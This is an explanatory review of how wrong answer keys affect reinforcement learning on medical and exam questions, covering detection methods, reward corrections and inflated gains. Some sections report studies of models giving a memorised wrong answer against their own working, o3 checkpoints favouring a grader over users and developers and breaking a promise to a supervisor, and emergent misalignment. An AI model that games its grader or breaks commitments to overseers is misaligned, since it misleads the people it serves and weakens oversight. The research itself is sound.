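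Real training is less hopeless than this, because most keys are right and the model has usually been trained on current guidelines before RLVR begins. But the reward on those 40 questions can't teach the model that the old rule is outdated, so that information has to come from another source.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what a model learns when the people who label its training data can be fooled. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train an added part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who have watched the footage. The reporter could become a "direct translator", which passes on what the system has worked out about the room, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching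 the footage would say. Both do equally well in training if the people never make a mistake, but if they make systematic mistakes, the human simulator does better because it copies them.

For exam questions, the counterpart of the human simulator is a model that predicts the answer that the examiners or MedCalc-Bench's scripts recorded. It gets the same reward as a truthful model on correctly keyed questions, and more on wrongly keyed ones whenever it can predict the error.

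Christiano and colleagues expected that developers could remove or tolerate such errors, and worried more that training might produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. But the error rate they call tolerable is low. If 10,000 examples are enough to train a truthful reporter, they say, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. MedQA's rate of about 3% is roughly 300 times that figure, although isolated mistakes would not favour a model that predicts the key. The researchers also deliberately consider the worst case, identifying a way for training to fail without estimating how likely that is.

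### What the worry requires

Wrong keys would teach a model to set aside what it knows only if several things were true:

- The errors are predictable from the question. MedCalc-Bench's faulty scripts and outdated guidelines meet this condition, but a typo doesn't unless the model memorises the question.
- The model has the correct answer too. If it has only ever read the old methadone rule, it is simply mistaken.
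- Some rollouts predict the key, and this pays better than simpler habits. Always using the old rule already earns 30 of the 40 methadone rewards, with no need to predict anything about the key. A fully truthful model would still earn 99.7% of the rewards in the whole set, so there is little left to gain.
- The habit carries over to questions outside training. A model that gives outdated doses only in exam questions would distort test scores, but it would do much less harm than one that gives them to patients.

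### A model that computed 24 and answered 48

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one case, the correct area of a triangle was 24 cm², but the answer key was wrong, and training had rewarded the model for answering 48. In the transcript, the model repeatedly worked out 24, wrote 48 and complained that it kept doing so by accident. It then derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

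Anthropic often saw this behaviour on questions with wrong keys. For one question, its researchers traced the model's answer of 48 to a pattern of internal activity that was already present during the problem statement, before any calculation. When they used a tool to translate this activity into text, the text described the problem as a classic whose standard answer is 48. The model had apparently memorised an answer to that question.

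This meets the definition of knowing, because the model's working gives 24. But it doesn't look like an attempt to please a grader. The published excerpt never mentions a key or a reward, and memorising 48 for one triangle doesn't help with any other. Anthropic also saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use.

*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary, estimates that the behaviour occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% rarer in Claude Mythos Preview. These figures don't measure how often models learn wrong keys, because the conflict is visible only while correct working competes with the memorised answer. A model that had learned to write reasoning that fits the wrong answer would show no conflict.

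### Memorised answers and learned patterns

A model that matches wrong keys more often than chance may have memorised the questions or learned the mistakes behind the keys. Med-Gemini matched at least about 20 of MedQA's 37 doubtful keys. A model with the same overall accuracy would have matched about one if its mistakes were spread evenly. But some of the doubtful keys may be right, and a wrong key is often a tempting option.

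Models may well have memorised well-known tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs that six leading models had memorised an average of 72.5% of the MMLU questions sampled, although its criteria included partial matches. Accuracy in law fell by 20 points when the researchers replaced the questions' original wording with indirect references to the same content.

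One way to check is to correct the keys and see whether scores drop. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes such a check on a test of which meaning a word has in a given sentence. If models had been repeating the old public labels, their accuracy should have dropped on the items that human reviewers corrected. It did not, which suggests that the models were working out the meanings.

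Standard tests for memorisation are less useful after reinforcement learning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives results for three methods of detecting that a Llama model had seen the test questions. After GRPO training, the methods' average scores were between 47% and 57%, where guessing would score 50%.

New questions are a better way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a model gives the old rule's answer, that 70 mg of methadone a day is equivalent to 840 mg of morphine. If it has only memorised that answer, it should still convert 90 mg correctly, but if it has learned the old rule, it will get 90 mg wrong too. If it gives the current conversion factor when a pharmacist asks for it directly, it still has the correct rule but isn't using it. The published scores of models trained on MedCalc-Bench's original keys aren't enough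 to tell which of these happened.

### Does reinforcement learning make models side with the grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, a more general tendency they call reward-seeking. This is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. They behave differently when a wrong key is predictable, because the reward-seeking model gives the keyed answer even though the developers want the correct one.

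The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one coding style, such as single quotation marks, and users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured how far the style followed the grader's supposed preference. They first tested this method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified that party in most cases.

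They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Results changed much less in comparisons without the grader.

In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

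| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late checkpoint therefore mostly did what it believed the grader favored, even against its developers' wishes. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader instead of the user. This is close to giving a keyed answer while knowing it is wrong, except that the model could see the grading rule.

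The evidence is limited because the run had no safety training, and the increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but mixed on the other two. The study also didn't vary the share of wrong keys, so it can't show whether they contributed. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing the reward. A model could likewise give outdated doses because training strengthened the old rule, without having any belief about a grader.

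Reading a model's reasoning wouldn't settle whether it knows the keyed answer is wrong. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A better test would be to train copies of a model on question sets in which 0%, 3% or 30% of the keys are wrong in a patterned way, and apply the invented-document method to each copy.

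### Can rewarding wrong answers change unrelated behaviour?

Wrong keys might also affect behaviour that has nothing to do with the exam. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment rose as training progressed and was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

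The team thinks this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and playing an unpleasant one is an easy way to produce bad advice. They found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o associated with such a character, which they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites several other studies with similar conclusions.

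An outdated exam key looks more like an honest mistake than like malice, but that may not make it safer to train on. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The share of wrong answers is a bigger difference from ordinary exam training, because the grader in the reinforcement learning runs always favoured inaccurate answers. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad data only in supervised fine-tuning, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad data, the misalignment score was zero, although the toxic persona was already more active. They warn that 25% is not a lower bound, because deliberately planted data can change a model's behaviour at much smaller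 shares.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on health, legal, financial and coding data that was 10% to 90% incorrect. They report insignificant effects at 10% to 25% incorrect in their results section, but a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10% in their conclusion. They also used the original GPT-4o as their "100% correct" case instead of fine-tuning a model on only correct data, so fine-tuning itself could account for part of any drop. The study is therefore weak evidence about low error rates.

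Later work suggests the effect is less general than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it and kept over 90% of the gain on the intended task.

Diluting the bad data may not be enough to prevent misalignment, though. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat data to harmful financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. All the advice on the chosen subject was still bad. If misalignment depends on the share of bad data within a subject, a low error rate across a whole dataset is less reassuring when nearly all the keys on one subject are wrong.

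The measured rates of wrong keys in MMLU (1.4%) and MedQA (about 3%) are below the 5% at which Wang and colleagues saw no misalignment. MedCalc-Bench's rate of roughly 22% is close to the 25% at which they saw misalignment, but its wrong keys are mostly miscalculated scores, not harmful advice. None of these studies tested reinforcement learning with a few percent of wrong keys, so the comparison relies on results from a different training method. An easy first test would be to put the same 44 questions to the mathematics models that other teams have already trained at noise rates from 10% to 100%.

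## Can wrong keys be found, or can the algorithm compensate for them?

Models can find some wrong keys before training starts, which greatly reduces the experts' work, but they tend to miss wrong keys that match their own mistakes. Compensating during training has been less successful, as changes to the algorithm have not restored the accuracy lost to wrong keys. The most promising method replaces suspicious keys during training, but researchers have tested it only on mathematics problems with deliberately added errors.

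### Asking a model to judge each question

Precision is the share of flagged questions that have wrong keys, and recall is the share of questions with wrong keys that get flagged. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a method flags 50 questions, 20 of which have wrong keys. Its precision is 20/50, or 40%, and its recall is 20/30, or 67%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall leaves wrong keys in the training set. Recall is harder to measure because someone also has to check the unflagged questions.

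Gema and colleagues had checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, so they could test whether models could find the same faults. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B to label each question "ok" or "not ok". With a plain instruction, recall was 10% to 29%. With examples of each fault and a request to reason step by step, it rose to 25% to 49%.

Claude 3 Opus reached a recall of about 83% when it could also read related passages from Wikipedia, but it raised many false alarms. Gema and colleagues don't report precision separately. Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29%. This implies a precision of very roughly 17%, so about five in six of its flags would have been wrong.

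Those models date from 2024, and current ones are much better, but it is still unclear how precise a current model is at flagging wrong medical keys. No clinician had checked the flags that Claude Opus 5.5 raised in the audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal. The researchers have published the flags, with the reasons for each, so that clinicians can check them.

Truong and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 identified flawed questions with 98% precision when it reviewed 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. However, about 28 of the 30 or so flawed questions had marking faults, such as a program that rejected "$7.00" because the key was 7. Only one had a wrong key, so the result is weak evidence that o1 can find wrong keys.

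### Odd patterns across many models

The main method that Truong and colleagues propose needs only a record of which models matched which keys, so no model has to judge the question. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test are more likely to match the key. If the key is wrong, strong models may answer correctly and lose the point, while a few weak ones pick the keyed answer by mistake. In that case, the models that match the key tend to do worse on the rest of the test.

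To find questions that may have wrong keys, Truong and colleagues use the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely success on one question goes with success on another. For each question, they average its correlations with all the other questions in the test. They prove that this average should never be negative if the test measures a single ability, so reviewers start with the questions where it is lowest.

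Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine sets, and the precision of 84% is the highest of the nine. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed MedQA and two medical subjects in MMLU. In MedQA they mostly complained of missing information and of options too similar to tell apart. In MMLU's clinical knowledge questions they also found plainly wrong keys, including one according to which blood lactate falls during intense exercise.

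Recall is less certain. Earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as flawed, and the method found many of these near the top of its list but fewer and fewer further down. The reviewer also found 16 flawed questions that the earlier annotators had missed, so the 88 questions used to measure recall were an incomplete set.

The method works best with results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. A public leaderboard supplied these for the nine test sets, and the calculation then took about a minute per set. Training sets have no such leaderboard. Running 60 models once on MedQA's 10,178 training questions would mean generating about 610,000 answers. For MedMCQA's training questions, it would be about 11 million.

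Some wrong keys would still go undetected. If no model matches the key, scores on that question don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything else. If the strongest models match a wrong key, perhaps because they memorised it, the question looks sound. A sound question can also look faulty if it tests a different skill from the rest of the set.

Counting how many models match each key can flag the keys that no model matches. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and rechecked every question on which at most one model matched the key. They found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. The other questions they rechecked were hard, depended on an image or needed a result from an earlier question.

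Agreement among models is better for finding doubtful keys than for correcting them. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer on 94 of the questions that every model missed according to the key. The automated reviewers rejected the key for 59 of these (63%), but the second reviewer chose the models' answer for only 45.

### Replacing the wrong options with cities

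Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, used the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A to D. They first measured how evenly a model spreads probability over the options it doesn't choose. Different models gave almost unrelated results for the same question, so this measure could describe a whole dataset but not identify flawed items.

To check individual questions, they replaced every option except the keyed one with the name of a city. This should make the keyed answer obvious, and three small models' average accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. Human reviewers then examined the 30 questions across four datasets that the models still missed. The models missed 21 of these because of the method itself. For example, if a question asks which option is *not* a symptom, every city is a correct answer. Of the other nine, three had wrong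 keys.

Song and Park also compared their flags with Gema and colleagues' annotations for 373 MMLU questions, nine of them flawed. The city test flagged only two questions, both flawed, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 22%. Adding flags from GPT-4o-mini raised the total to 11, four of them flawed, which lowered precision to 36% and raised recall to 44%. With only nine flawed questions, catching one more or one fewer would change recall by 11 points.

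The test also works poorly on the most tempting wrong keys. In the urination case from MedQA, suppose the key is syphilis and the test replaces the other options with Oslo, Lima and Cairo. A model will choose syphilis because it is the only disease on the list, so the wrong key will pass.

### Recomputing the answer

In the MedCalc-Bench audit by Ye and colleagues, physicians disagreed with 40 of the 50 disputed keys they examined, so the model's recomputations had 80% precision in these cases. Precision may be lower for smaller disagreements. Recall is unknown because the physicians reviewed no questions where the old and new keys agreed.

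Replacing every disputed key automatically would still leave many wrong, because 13 of the 50 recomputed keys also differed from the physicians' answers. Where those answers showed that the model had misunderstood a scoring rule, the team also revised its keys for other questions on the same calculator, including questions the physicians had not reviewed.

| Method | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
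|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus with Wikipedia passages (Gema and colleagues) | 5,700 MMLU questions | Not reported | 83% |
| Correlation across models (Truong and colleagues) | 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine sets | Up to 84% | Not known for most sets |
| City names (Song and Park) | 373 MMLU questions, nine flawed | 100% | 22% |
| City names plus GPT-4o-mini (Song and Park) | Same | 36% | 44% |
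| Five recomputations (Ye and colleagues) | 50 large disagreements | 80% | Not known |

### Mistakes that models share

All these methods depend on models disagreeing with a wrong key. If the models make the same mistake as the key, they will confirm the wrong answer, and if they share a mistake on a question whose key is correct, they will outvote the correct key.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, are worth only about two independent votes because their errors overlap so much. If independent judges were each wrong 10% of the time, nine would all be wrong in one case in a billion, while two would both be wrong in one case in a hundred.

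*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the model also saw retrieved evidence against its answer, it changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Such evidence therefore helps to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, but the model still kept most of its wrong answers. If the answer keys decided which answers counted as wrong, some of those answers may have been correct and the keys wrong.

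The wrong keys that match models' common mistakes are the hardest to find, and they are also the ones that training reinforces. Using a much stronger model as the auditor should help, since it won't make some of the mistakes that the model in training makes. When a key is based on an outdated guideline, looking up the current version should work better than polling models again.

### Correcting the reward

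A developer can try to adjust the rewards for the errors expected in the keys, without finding the wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. If the checking program rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, *J*, the measure of reward quality, is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

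Backward correction changes the rewards so that their averages are what a perfect checker would give. The formula is

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / *J*.

An accepted answer now earns (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one earns (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.14. Forward correction instead reweights the updates so that they point in the right direction on average. It needs only the false negative rate, here 0.2, and gives accepted answers a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones a weight of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

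| | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.70 |

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and forward correction was more stable when there was a lot of noise. The formula suggests that this is because backward correction magnifies the effect of each random error when it widens the gap between the two rewards. If *J* is 0.1, the gap becomes ten times as large.

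Backward correction would have no effect in standard GRPO if the developer applied one pair of error rates to the whole dataset before calculating advantages. The correction shifts and scales every reward in a group by the same amounts. GRPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes both changes.

The larger problem is that both methods assume that errors are independent and that the developer knows how common they are. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates how often rewards flip and then corrects for it. But a wrong key doesn't flip rewards at random. If the key to the urination case is syphilis, backward correction gives every syphilis rollout a reward of 1.29 and every chlamydia rollout −0.14 on every pass through the data, so training still favors the wrong diagnosis.

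The formula would work if the developer entered the error rates for that one question, which are both 100%. *J* would then be −1, and the correction would swap the two rewards. But a developer who knew those rates could correct the key instead.

Cai and colleagues also suggest estimating the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. This can catch marking errors, but it can't catch a wrong key if the small model compares answers with the same key.

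### Five algorithms at a 50% noise rate

Zhu and Kang tested forward correction and four other changes to GRPO on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong keys.

| Algorithm | Main change to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Leaves out the division by the standard deviation |
| DAPO | Discards unanimous groups and lets updates raise a word's probability further than they can lower it |
| TIS | Corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them; also discards unanimous groups |
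| SAPO | Adapts the limits on how far an update can go |
| PGFC | Applies Cai and colleagues' forward correction |

All five methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with correct keys. None beat plain GRPO with the same wrong keys by more than two points on every test. They also did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts.

Only forward correction was designed for wrong rewards, so the experiment tests general improvements broadly but includes just one noise correction. Zhu and Kang gave that correction the true noise rate, which is an unrealistic advantage. DAPO and TIS may even increase the influence of active wrong keys, because they discard unanimous groups.

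Forward correction did no better on real errors. When Zhu and Kang applied it to the uncorrected database questions from BIRD, the models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected questions, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points lower without it. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did clearly worse with the correction than without it.

*VIMPO* (2026) reports a more favourable result for another algorithm, whose updates depend less directly on any single reward. The algorithm still outperformed GRPO when 25% of rewards were flipped at random, though both lost accuracy. Random flips are again an easier test than wrong keys.

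More compute doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that more rollouts per question did not remove the loss of accuracy in two small Qwen models trained on GSM8K with false positives and false negatives. This counts against the theory that noise only slows learning, at least for models of that size.

### Replacing keys during training

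Online Label Refinement, which Yang and colleagues introduced, tries to find the wrong keys while the model is learning. It relies on the early carry-over from soundly keyed questions, which makes the correct answer more common even where the key is wrong. The method has four steps:

1. Train on the original keys for the first few passes through the data. Five passes worked best for mathematics.
2. On each pass, record the most common answer among the question's rollouts and the share of rollouts that gave it.
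3. Check whether that share has been rising, and whether the current majority answer is also the one that has led most often so far.
4. If both conditions hold, reward the majority answer instead of the key. Otherwise, keep the key.

Suppose chlamydia is the most common answer in the urination case on five successive passes, with 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight rollouts. A line fitted to its share of the rollouts rises by about 9 percentage points per pass. This is above the 5-point threshold that worked best in the mathematics experiments, so the method would replace a key of syphilis with chlamydia.

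In a run with 50% active wrong keys, over 90% of the replacement answers were correct, and later nearly all were. Dropping either of the two conditions lowered that accuracy by about 20 points.

The table shows how many points the method added to plain GRPO's average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The other tests are the three that are mostly or entirely multiple-choice.

| Noise rate | Mathematics, inactive keys | Mathematics, active keys | Other tests, inactive keys | Other tests, active keys |
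|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The gains are all positive, but they vary erratically, which suggests a good deal of chance. At 90% active noise, the method only brought the mathematics score back to about where it was before training. With 4,000 problems instead of 800, and with half the keys wrong and active, it added 3.6 points in mathematics but only 0.4 on the other tests.

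On the other tests, Online Label Refinement scored 53.9 at 50% active noise, lower than two other methods. TTRL, which does not use the keys and rewards the majority answer from the start, scored 57.7, and a penalty on overconfident predictions scored 56.2. In mathematics, Online Label Refinement scored about five points higher than both.

A standard remedy for wrong labels in image classification is to train only on the examples that a model fits most easily, on the assumption that their labels are probably right. In GRPO, this method lowered the mathematics score by 17.4 points. The easiest examples to fit in GRPO are often unanimous groups, from which the model learns nothing.

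*DE-Venus* also reports that Online Label Refinement helped at every noise rate, but this adds little independent support. The paper uses the same model and kinds of artificial errors as Yang and colleagues, and its largest gains match theirs to the first decimal place.

Neither paper tests the method on real annotation errors or trains on multiple-choice questions. One reason to expect more trouble with either is that a systematic error can pass both checks. In the methadone example, 30 of the 40 keys follow the outdated rule. Training would make the outdated answer steadily more common, and the method could then overwrite the ten correct keys.

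Most keys in an ordinary exam set are already correct, so a method that replaces keys can do more harm than good. Suppose 3% of 10,000 keys are wrong, and the method replaces 40% of the wrong keys and 40% of the correct ones. If 95% of the replacements are correct, it fixes about 114 wrong keys but makes about 194 correct ones wrong. To do more good than harm, the replacements must be correct more often than the original keys, in this case more than 97% of the time. The lowest noise rate that Yang and colleagues tested was 10%.

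A developer could avoid this risk by using the majority answers as flags for an expert instead of replacing the keys automatically.

### What expert review costs

Ye and colleagues argue that computing time, unlike physicians' hours, is easy to buy. Published audits usually give the number of experts rather than the hours they worked. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, describes a set of 3,800 questions with five model answers each. Nine physicians each reviewed 1,000 questions, and a tenth helped settle disagreements.

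Screening can be worthwhile even if it misses half of the wrong keys, as a rough calculation shows. If three doctors review each question and each needs five minutes, checking all of MedQA's 10,178 training questions would take about 2,500 hours. If about 295 keys are wrong, a screen with 50% precision and 50% recall would flag about 295 questions, including half of those with wrong keys. The doctors could review the flagged questions in about 74 hours, or 3% of the time needed to check the full set.

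The other half would stay in the training set, and many would probably be mistakes that models share. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged questions would at least show how many wrong keys remain. Three doctors could check 300 of these questions in another 75 hours.

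## Are the reported gains larger than the errors?

The largest gains that developers report for reinforcement learning on medical questions are too big to be explained by wrong test keys, but wrong keys could explain many of the smaller gains, including most differences between training methods. A weak baseline can inflate a gain by more than wrong keys do.

### How much wrong keys can add

Let *e* be the share of test questions with a wrong key. A model's score is then

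measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on sound questions + *e* × agreement with the wrong keys.

Wrong keys usually make a real gain look slightly smaller. Physicians unanimously judged about 2.9% of MedQA's test keys to be probably wrong, so *e* is 0.029. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on sound questions from 70% to 80%, and its answers match 30% of the wrong keys both before and after. Its measured score rises by 9.7 points instead of 10. If its answers match only 20% of the wrong keys after training, the measured gain is 9.4 points.

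Wrong keys can also create a false gain. If training taught the model no medicine but made it agree with more of the wrong keys, its score would still rise, by at most *e*. On MedQA that is 2.9 points, which a model would gain only if it went from matching none of the wrong keys to matching all of them. Med-Gemini matched a little over half. A model that moved from 30% agreement to 57% would gain 0.8 points, so a realistic false gain on MedQA is about one point.

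Chance matters as much as wrong keys. A score of 91% on MedQA's 1,273 questions has a 95% margin of about ±1.6 points. For the difference between two scores around 70%, the margin is about ±3.5 points if the scores are treated as independent. It is somewhat smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions. A gain of more than about 6.5 points on MedQA is therefore larger than the margins for chance and wrong keys combined.

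### Gains in medicine

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the two AlphaMed models from Llama 3.1 models, using GRPO on 19,178 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. The reward depended only on the final answer letter.

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model in two stages. They first trained it to imitate reasoning generated by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o comparing the model's answers with the keys. They report scores after each stage, which shows how much reinforcement learning contributed.

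Two papers add other kinds of reward. *FaithMed* (2026) compares rewarding only the final answer with also rewarding individual reasoning steps, which a Gemini model judges. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) rewards a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, partly for using the right medical concepts, and compares the result with the same model after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Test | Before | After | Gain | Wrong keys in the test | Same source as training questions? |
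|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed 8B | MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 17.5 | 2.9% | Yes |
| AlphaMed 70B | MedQA | 78.4% | 87.5% | 9.1 | 2.9% | Yes |
| AlphaMed 70B | MedMCQA | 72.5% | 75.1% | 2.6 | Not known | Partly |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, reinforcement learning stage | MedQA | 69.0% | 72.6% | 3.6 | 2.9% | Yes |
| FaithMed 1.7B, final answers only | MedQA | 49.2% | 50.9% | 1.7 | 2.9% | Probably |
| FaithMed 1.7B, answers and steps | MedQA | 49.2% | 61.4% | 12.2 | 2.9% | Probably |
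| FaithMed 1.7B, final answers only | MedCalc-Bench | 15.3% | 27.1% | 11.8 | About 22% | Probably |
| Phi-3-mini, concept reward | MedQA | 68.0% | 70.0% | 2.0 | 2.9% | Probably |
| AlphaMed 70B | GPQA, medical questions | 55.7% | 77.5% | 21.7 | About 8% invalid | No |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, reinforcement learning stage | GPQA, molecular biology | 53.5% | 59.7% | 6.2 | About 8% invalid | No |

On MedQA, both AlphaMed gains and FaithMed's 12.2-point gain are larger than wrong keys and chance could produce together. HuatuoGPT-o1's 3.6-point gain is larger than wrong keys alone could produce, but wrong keys and chance together could account for it. Reinforcement learning also raised HuatuoGPT-o1's score on all seven tests that Chen and colleagues report, which makes it more likely that the MedQA gain is real.

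The gains of 1.7 and 2.0 points may not be real. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* reports an interval from a loss of three points to a gain of seven. Its three training runs ended within about one point of each other, which shows that the training was repeatable. But all three used the same test questions, so their agreement does not show how the result would change with different ones.

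MedCalc-Bench is the only medical test in the table where wrong keys could account for a large gain. If *FaithMed* used the original keys, the wrong ones could account for at most about 22 points, and the gain was 11.8. To produce that whole gain, the model's agreement with the wrong keys would have had to rise by 54 percentage points. That is unlikely, since Ye and colleagues' model also improved on the physicians' cases after training on the original keys. But nobody can tell from the score how much of the 11.8 points came from better calculation.

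### When training and test share a source

Agreement with wrong keys is most likely to rise when the training and test questions come from the same source. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains on MedQA and MedMCQA and tests on MedQA, describes strict separation of its training questions from every test set. This prevents the model from seeing the test answers, but the model can still learn an outdated guideline if the question bank's answer keys rely on it in both the training and test sets.

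The method behind HuatuoGPT-o1 could encourage this. GPT-4o revised its reasoning until it reached the answer in the key, and the team discarded a question only after three failed searches. If the key's answer was wrong and GPT-4o reached it, HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from an argument for a wrong answer.

AlphaMed had less opportunity to memorise individual answer keys. It trained for 300 steps of 64 questions each, a total of 19,200 questions, or about one pass through the data. It could still have learned a mistake that many questions share.

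A test from another source is a useful check on reported gains. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on MedQA with reinforcement learning and compared it with a copy trained on the same answers by supervised fine-tuning. The two scored about the same on MedQA's test. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, whose answer key has a different origin from MedQA's, the reinforcement learning model was about eight points ahead. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than five points on that many questions.

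However, the comparison also favors reinforcement learning because the fine-tuned copy had to answer directly, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could reason first. That difference may account for part of the eight-point gap.

### Weak baselines

The same problem affects the AlphaMed results, and it is larger than the problem of wrong keys. Both *Beyond Distillation* and the HuatuoGPT-o1 paper report that the untrained Llama 3.1 8B scores 58.7% on MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the same model the same 1,273 questions, let it reason before answering, and got 67.5%. Against that baseline, AlphaMed 8B's gain falls from 17.5 points to 8.7, and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B's gain from both stages falls from 13.9 to 5.1.

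Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 84.8% instead of 78.4%. With that score, AlphaMed 70B would be only 2.7 points ahead, which is less than the bound for wrong answer keys. This comparison is less exact because Vals AI used a different selection of MedQA questions.

The required answer format may explain some of the spread. Before training, the AlphaMed team had Llama 3.1 8B attempt every training question five times, ending each attempt with a letter in a box. Going by their counts for MedQA's training questions, about 41% of the attempts matched the key, and 43% of the questions had no matching attempt. The model gets 59% to 67% on similar questions elsewhere, so it was probably losing many points because it failed to box its answer. Part of what it learned in training would then have been to box its answers. Zhang and colleagues observed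 this problem in their own model, which reasoned adequately early in training but ignored the required format.

A smaller experiment in the AlphaMed paper suggests the same conclusion. Training on just 1,200 questions raised the 8B model's MedQA score by up to 15.5 points, so the other 18,000 or so questions added only about two points.

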